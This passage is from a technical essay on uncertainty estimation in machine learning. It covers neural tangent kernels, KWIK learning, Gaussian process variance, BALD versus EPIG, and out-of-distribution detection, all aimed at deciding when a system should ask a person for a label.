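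The same calculation makes it less likely that different networks would find different rules. Every member of the ensemble trains on the same data, so in this setting every member's first step follows the same line. The members would need to break the tie later. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* also describes a pattern called specialisation, in which individual units become linked to individual features. This could allow one network to depend mainly on make and another mainly on brightness, but random starting weights may not produce both.

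### A kernel taken from a trained network

Researchers can also compute the NTK of an ordinary trained network and use it as the kernel of a Gaussian process. *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) does this for networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The labels come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so choosing which arrangements of atoms to label saves a lot of computing time.

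Their network has 724,240 parameters. For each arrangement, they take the gradient of the predicted energy with respect to all of them and compress it by random projection to 512 numbers, φ(x). The uncertainty is

U(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)

where F is the sum of φφᵀ over the training set and λ is a constant. This is the posterior variance of the linear kernel with gradients as the features.

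As in Bergna and colleagues' method, the labels affect the uncertainty only through the network's earlier training. Ananth and Yue use this to select arrangements in batches of 50. After each choice, they update the scores of all remaining candidates as if the chosen arrangement were already in the training set, which requires only its gradient. This avoids choosing 50 near-copies of one unfamiliar arrangement. After completing the batch, they obtain the labels and retrain the network, which changes the kernel.

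They compared the method with an ensemble of three networks. The first two rows below show how closely the uncertainty followed the actual force errors on four molecules. The other rows show results from a dataset of chemical reactions.

| | AdaptNTK | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with error | 0.683 | 0.642 |
| Linear correlation with error | 0.706 | 0.661 |
| Labels needed for a force error of about 4 | about 450 | close to 1,000 |
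| Force error with 1,000 labels | about 1 | about 4 |
| Time for one selection cycle | 2,423 s | 6,225 s |

Force errors are in kilocalories per mole per ångström. Much of the gain in the third and fourth rows comes from updating the scores within a batch. Without those updates, the force error with 1,000 labels was about 3 instead of 1.2. The correlations don't depend on the updates, but an ensemble of three gives a noisy estimate of its own variance, so a larger ensemble might have closed the gap. Ananth and Yue also note that they tested only gas-phase molecules and did not compare their method with others designed to choose diverse batches.

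These are strong results for a score that ignores the labels between training runs. The score measures novelty in the network's own features, which suits this task because the quantum calculation defines what each label means and the main problem is finding arrangements missing from the data. The score would not show that a person's labels fit two rules.

### From the limit to practical ensembles

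When the networks in an ensemble are very wide, train on squared error and stay close to their starting weights, the variance between members is provably a novelty score, with distance defined by the architecture. A designer who wants only that variance can get it with less compute from random network distillation (RND). Training more members will not make it possible to detect an undecided concept.

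It is harder to say how close a practical ensemble is to the limit. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, compared infinite-width calculations with ensembles of 150 networks with only 30 units per hidden layer, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs and simulated readings from a particle detector. The spread of the test error across an ensemble, relative to its average, was of the same order of magnitude at both widths and stopped depending on the size of the training set once that was large enough. This gives some support for using the limit to estimate the overall size of the uncertainty. But the comparison used errors summed over a whole test set, so it can't show that the disagreement at each input is the same at both widths, or that it would stay the same if the labels changed.

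The hidden layers of practical ensembles learn from the labels, and many of these ensembles train on cross-entropy, so the limit does not show that they ignore their labels. Learned features may explain why the ensemble in Wizgall and colleagues' test did somewhat better than a Gaussian process on the wines matched for distance.

Disagreement between ensemble members can depend on the labels without being a sign of an undecided concept. A scale factor, a change in the fitted probabilities and a stretch along the learned direction all make the variance depend on the labels, but none of them identifies the tank photograph whose label is in doubt. The members may also barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which studies networks for data such as molecules and social networks, reports that the members learned similar hypotheses, that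 their disagreement was close to zero, and that most of the ensemble's modest benefit came from averaging the predictions.

A direct test would be to train two ensembles on the same tank photographs, one with labels that follow distance and the other with labels that follow make, and compare the variance of their predictions for Soviet tanks under cloud. If the variances are equal, the ensembles are behaving as they would in the infinite-width limit. If the variance is clearly higher for the ensemble trained on make, showing each of its networks photographs that differ only in brightness would test whether some networks use make and others use brightness.

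## Using the variance to decide when to ask a person

The simplest rule for deciding when to ask a person is to ask whenever the posterior variance exceeds a threshold. For certain hypothesis classes, a learner that follows this rule is guaranteed to ask a limited number of questions and answer everything else accurately. But the guarantee holds only if the class contains the concept the person meant, and a class broad enough to safely include that concept can lead to many unnecessary questions.

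### Learners that must know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a demanding test for a learner that can decline to answer. They call it KWIK learning, after the paper's title. The rules are:

- The learner knows the hypothesis class. An adversary secretly picks the true function from that class.
- At each step the adversary picks an input. The learner must either predict the function's value there to within ε or say "I don't know".
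- After "I don't know", the learner sees the correct output, possibly with noise. After a prediction it sees nothing.
- One inaccurate prediction fails the whole run. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay within a limit that depends only on ε, δ and the class.

The test comes close to the alignment agenda's goal of querying the user "only when necessary", because guessing would break the accuracy rule and asking every time would break the limit on questions. *Reliable prediction*, an online article about predicting human answers, discusses KWIK learning for this purpose. The system would predict a person's answer when it expects to be reliable and gather training data otherwise.

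With a finite class of functions and no noise, the learner can keep a list of every function that matches the labels so far. If they all agree about a new input, it gives their answer, and if they don't, it asks. Its decision to ask therefore depends on the labels, which determine the functions that remain on the list. Each reply eliminates at least one function, so a class of N functions needs at most N − 1 questions. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 questions to predict fights among 1,024 possible groups.

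The class of all weighted sums of d features is infinite, but without noise a learner needs to ask at most d questions. Suppose the input (1, 1, 1) has the value 3 and (1, 0, 0) has the value 1. Then (0, 1, 1) must have the value 2, because it is the first input minus the second. The value of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything. The learner therefore asks only when a new input is not a weighted sum of earlier ones, which it can check without looking at the labels.

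The tank photographs illustrate the problem this difference causes. Suppose the colleague's labels are exact, and the four training photographs arrive one at a time, followed by the close-up of a Soviet tank under cloud.

| Hypothesis class | Questions if labels follow distance | Questions if labels follow make |
|---|---|---|
| Any weighted sum of the three features | 3 | 3 |
| One feature with an unknown weight | 2 | 3 |

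Both learners request labels for the two bright Soviet tanks and can then infer the labels of the American ones. The learner that allows any weighted sum always requests a label for the Soviet tank under cloud, while the one-feature learner does so only if make and brightness are both still consistent with the labels it has seen.

The number of questions saved grows quickly from one as the number of features increases. With 1,000 features and photographs that combine them at random, the learner that allows any weighted sum asks about nearly all of the first 1,000 photographs. The one-feature learner asks an average of about 11 questions, because each reply eliminates roughly half of the remaining features.

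#### Several classes at once

Li, Littman and Walsh also show how to combine learners for different classes. The combined learner asks for a label when any member needs one or when two members give different answers, and it then drops every member that was wrong. With k members, the number of label requests is at most the sum of the members' individual limits plus k − 1.

One of their examples combines the class of all straight lines with the class of functions that give the distance from some unknown point on the number line. The learner is given the labels 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8. Only one line and one distance function, the distance from 4, fit these labels. At x = 1 the line gives 5/3 and the distance function gives 3, so the learner asks. If the label at x = 8 had been 8 instead of 4, the line and the distance from 0 would both have given 1 at x = 1, and the learner would have answered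 without asking.

At x = 1, no uncertainty remains within either member's class, so all of the uncertainty is about which class is right. Between-concept variance measures this uncertainty, and here it comes with a guarantee if someone has listed the classes.

### Deciding from the inputs alone

For noisy labels, Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for weighted sums. It stores the inputs it has asked about and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary, the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Let λ be the sum of the stored inputs' squared components along a direction. Given a new input x, the algorithm computes two numbers:

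- For the directions where λ is at least 1, it divides the squared component of x by λ and adds up the results.
- For the directions where λ is less than 1, it adds up the squared components of x without dividing.

The algorithm makes a prediction if the square roots of both sums are below their thresholds. Otherwise, it asks a person. It uses the labels only after this decision, when it fits the weights for its prediction, so the decision to ask depends only on the past and present inputs.

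With a noise variance of 1, the linear kernel's posterior variance is always between half the total of these two sums and the full total. This is because it divides each squared component by 1 + λ, which is between λ and 2λ where λ is at least 1, and between 1 and 2 where λ is smaller. Strehl and Littman's algorithm therefore amounts to a threshold on the variance, with separate limits for well-covered and poorly covered directions.

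*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) proves that Gaussian processes are KWIK learnable too, and uses this to show that a reinforcement learner that models its environment with them can explore efficiently. If such a learner decides when to ask by comparing the variance under a fixed kernel with a fixed threshold, its decisions also depend only on the inputs, because the observed outputs do not appear in the formula for the posterior variance.

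A variance threshold limits the number of questions the system asks. With the kernel on all three tank features, a noise variance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the system asks only about photographs whose variance is above 0.5, so each reply provides at least ½ log(1 + 0.5/0.1), or 0.90 nats, of information about the three weights. But n replies can provide at most (3/2) log(1 + 10n) nats. Eight replies would have to provide at least 7.2 nats but could provide at most 6.6, so the system never asks more than seven questions, however many photographs arrive and whatever the colleague says about them.

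### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The accuracy guarantee holds only if the true function is in the hypothesis class, so MacKay's warning about assuming a correct hypothesis space applies here. If the class contains only functions of the make of tank but the colleague labels by brightness, a learner with exact labels asks about only one photograph and mislabels every Soviet tank under cloud. Li, Littman and Walsh require the limit on questions to hold even when the true function is outside the class, but they drop the accuracy requirement in that case. The system can therefore stop asking while its predictions are still wrong.

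A broader class makes this failure less likely but increases the number of questions. Strehl and Littman's limit on the number of questions for noisy weighted sums grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features, d, multiplies the limit by about 8, and halving the permitted error, ε, multiplies it by about 16. These are worst-case limits, and an actual learner may need far fewer questions. Noise increases the number of observations needed even in the simplest problem, estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads. Li, Littman and Walsh's formula allows 185 flips for an estimate within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

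Forbidding mistakes can require even more questions when the rule has the form "say yes if all of these features are present" and the learner doesn't know which of n features count. A learner that can guess "no" when unsure, and finds out when it is wrong, makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. Strict KWIK learning therefore makes sense when one mistake would be a disaster, but it is a poor standard when a person can easily correct the system later.

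### Questions that no answer can change

A system can also choose which inputs to ask a person about, instead of waiting for difficult ones to arrive. If the kernel and noise level are fixed, it can list all its questions in advance, like the schedule for the temperature sensors, by repeatedly picking the input with the largest variance and adding it to the training set without its label.

Asking where the variance is largest is wasteful when a reply makes other questions pointless. Suppose the café trainee has worked out that the manager decides by how long the milk has been open, with a single cut-off somewhere between 24 and 72 hours. The trainee models "keep" as 1 and "throw out" as −1, treats the answers as exact, and uses the kernel exp(−|x − x′|). The variance is then largest in the middle of the widest gap, so the trainee asks about milk open for 48 hours, then 36 and 60, then 30,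 42, 54 and 66.

If the manager keeps the 48-hour milk, the younger cartons are safe too, but the list still includes the questions about 30, 36 and 42 hours. The seven questions together locate the cut-off to within six hours. A trainee who used the replies could do the same with three, halving the remaining range each time. Planning in advance therefore adds many more unnecessary questions when the person has a simple rule in mind than when any function the kernel allows is possible.

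#### Where to put the sensors

The choice of quantity to learn about also matters. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives a different criterion for each of three such quantities. The same choice arises in sensor placement. As Pourhabib (2026) recounts in *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL*, Krause and Guestrin proved in 2005 that information gain has diminishing returns when each reading's noise is independent, which is why choosing sensors one at a time works well. But Krause and colleagues later observed that choosing sites by entropy tends to put sensors at the boundary of the area, where part of their range falls outside it. They instead chose sites by how much information those sites would provide about the sites without sensors.

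In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, this improved score also depends only on the covariances, so an engineer can still choose all the sites before taking a reading. The new criterion makes the sensors cover the building better, but a surprising temperature still doesn't change the plan.

#### Examples for a language model

Pourhabib applies the same theory to a language model that turns company employees' questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The model does better if its prompt contains similar questions with correct SQL, but an expert has to write each example. Pourhabib uses a Gaussian process to model how accurately the language model handles different questions, and selects the ones whose answers would give the most information about that accuracy, taking at most one question from each topic in a batch.

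Pourhabib states that the selection does not depend on the labels once the kernel settings and noise estimates are given. The labels can influence it only if someone uses them to re-estimate those settings between rounds. Pourhabib therefore classifies the method as experimental design rather than active learning that adapts to labels.

At the same budget, the selected examples gave better SQL than examples chosen at random or by distance alone, both on a company's supply-chain data and on a public benchmark. But Pourhabib's controls show that the improvement came from selecting by topic. Picking a question at random within each topic matched the full method on both datasets when the labels were ideal. Choosing the question farthest from earlier examples within each topic helped a little at small budgets, and accounting for differences in noise made no measurable difference. Without the topic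 rule, selection by the information score used most of the budget on a single topic with 350 of the company's 477 questions.

In these experiments, a list of categories that people already had was useful, and the variance added almost nothing to it. Although the experiments concern coverage rather than rival meanings of a label, they show that a simple checklist may be able to produce the gains credited to a variance score.

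### Information about inputs that don't matter

A system that looks for the most informative question may choose one about an input that nobody will ever need. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this for the mutual information score, BALD, with a Gaussian process example. The kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²), the noise variance is 1, and we care only about inputs between 0 and 1. If we measure the function at M, 2M, 3M, ..., M², then as M grows, the measurements give unlimited information about the function, but the information they give about the values we care about goes to zero.

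Even with M = 10, ten measurements at x = 10, 20, ..., 100 provide about 3.5 nats of information about the function but only about 10⁻⁷¹ nats about its value at x = 1.

Real datasets contain points like these distant ones. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran BALD on pools of 100 to 100,000 unlabelled inputs, all from the same distribution, and allowed up to 50 labels. Accuracy fell as the pool grew, because larger pools contain more oddities for BALD to choose. They also cite a 2021 study of systems that answer questions about pictures, in which BALD did not beat random selection until the researchers removed much of the irrelevant material. *Reliable prediction* warns that a learner asking people for answers may similarly choose "weird" questions over informative ones. It suggests asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of the questions that come up.

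Bickford Smith and colleagues' remedy is the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG). It measures how much the label at a candidate input would reveal about the label at a random target input, drawn from the inputs on which the system will have to make predictions. For a Gaussian process in regression, the information about one target is

−½ log(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the posterior correlation between the candidate's label and the target's label. EPIG is the average of this over the targets.

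The earlier example with measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 shows the difference. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and we only need a prediction at x = 2.

| Candidate input | BALD (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2.02 | 1.67 |
| x = 3 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| x = 10 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

BALD ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order for this purpose. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, EPIG often gave better predictions than BALD. The gain was largest when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs, but EPIG also did better when the pool matched the target inputs. EPIG's main drawback is computing time, which for classifiers grows with the number of target inputs it averages over.

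EPIG selects questions for relevance, so it would stop a system from asking about tanks on the moon but would justify a question about Soviet tanks under cloud if the army expects to photograph some. But with a fixed kernel, the correlation ρ depends only on the inputs, so EPIG can't detect whether the labels already resolve a question. Every number in the table is the same for the labels (1, 1) and (5, −5).

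Labels can again affect which cases to ask about when the goal is not a simple prediction. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) choose batches of labels to reduce uncertainty about one stated quantity, such as the accuracy of a medical diagnosis system on patients whom doctors never screened. They simulate the labels each batch might produce and calculate how much uncertainty would remain. On real and synthetic data, planning just one step ahead beat common active-learning rules.

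Suppose the quantity is the squared error of an existing model that predicts c at some input. If the Gaussian process has mean m and variance v there, the variance of the squared error is 2v² + 4v(m − c)². The labels affect which questions are useful, but as in classification, they do so only through m, which doesn't identify the competing rules.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Someone who gives up on the variance and relies entirely on uncertainty about the label makes the opposite error. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that "Which of the known labels fits this input?" and "Does this input come from a different source?" are separate questions. A cat-versus-dog classifier may be very confident about an aeroplane that happens to have the features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

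They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set each classifier's uncertainty threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the usual standard. At that threshold, the classifiers accepted on average more than 60 percent of the novel images. On one set of striped textures, the uncertainty scores did no better than chance.

Familiar images caused errors too. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right, and the classifiers' predictions for them were rightly uncertain. When Li, Lu and colleagues tried to use uncertainty to separate these photographs from novel images, the score was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did even worse on novel data. It was 96 percent accurate on familiar pairs, but at the same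 kind of threshold it accepted more than 90 percent of the pairs from two other datasets.

#### Distance in the wrong features

Measuring distance does not automatically solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little, much as the posterior variance does with a linear kernel.

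Most of the features were irrelevant to the task. When the team kept only the combinations of features that best separated familiar from novel images, the detection score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But they needed the novel images to find those combinations. The best combinations for one set of novel images made detection worse on other sets, so a designer could not choose them once and reuse them.

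A network may also never learn the relevant feature. One network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same internal features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance computed from these features separated dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537. The distances were accurate for those features, but the features left out most of what distinguishes dogs from cats.

#### Does more data make the warning disappear?

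Li, Lu and colleagues give another argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect novelty. With enough training data, a model becomes almost certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero. Novel inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of novelty. They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer that distinguishes aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer became worse at detecting novel images and approached a model with no uncertainty about its weights.

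The argument is sound for a model with a fixed number of parameters whose training data cover every direction in its features, but it does not hold for every Gaussian process. With a squared-exponential kernel, the variance at inputs many length scales from the data stays at its prior level for any realistic amount of training data. Whether the variance still warns of inputs far from the data as the training set grows therefore depends on the designer's choice of kernel.

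More data doesn't always resolve doubt about a concept either. More photographs in which make and brightness coincide don't help the one-feature learner choose between those two features.

### Using two warnings together

A system that decides when to ask a person needs one measure for unfamiliar inputs and another for undecided concepts. The posterior variance under a broad fixed kernel can provide the first. It never exceeds the prior variance, so it is easiest to read as a share of the prior variance. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) uses the same fact to motivate its score. With the three-feature kernel, 67 percent of the prior variance remains for the Soviet tank under cloud and about 2 percent for a photograph like those in the training set.

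The between-concept variance can provide the other measure, but it requires several concepts that fit the labels. Keeping every such concept, as *version spaces* do, is possible only for small classes of concepts and is not always the best way to learn. *STAND*, a method that uses a little human instruction to learn when an action is appropriate, outperformed version spaces and accurately estimated when its performance on new examples was improving. Such an estimate of overall improvement could help a system decide when to stop its lessons, but it doesn't identify the carton on which two rules disagree.

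The two measures must come from different models, because within a single model the total variance includes the between-concept variance and so can't be smaller. With separate models, a smooth kernel may give low variance to the café's four-day-old milk even though the rules on a separate list of the manager's possible rules give different answers about it.

The right question for the person depends on whether the concepts disagree or the input is unfamiliar. If the concepts disagree, the person should say which one they meant, or label an input that separates them. If the input is unfamiliar but the listed concepts agree, the question is whether the list is missing a concept. The threshold for asking either question should depend on the stakes. If a mistake is ten times as bad as interrupting the person, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent.

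| Posterior variance | Between-concept variance | Example from the café | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The usual milk, in date and open since this morning | Answer without asking. Check a few such cases occasionally, because both measures miss a concept that is absent from both models. |
| Low | High | The usual milk, in date but open for four days | Ask which rule the person meant. More examples like the old ones won't help. |
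| High | Low | Coconut yoghurt, two weeks past its date and open for ten days | Answer if a mistake would be cheap. Otherwise, ask whether the known rules apply to this kind of product. |
| High | High | A sealed cheese of an unknown kind, a month past its date | Leave the decision to the person, and ask for the reason as well as the label. The label alone may reflect a special rule for cheese. |
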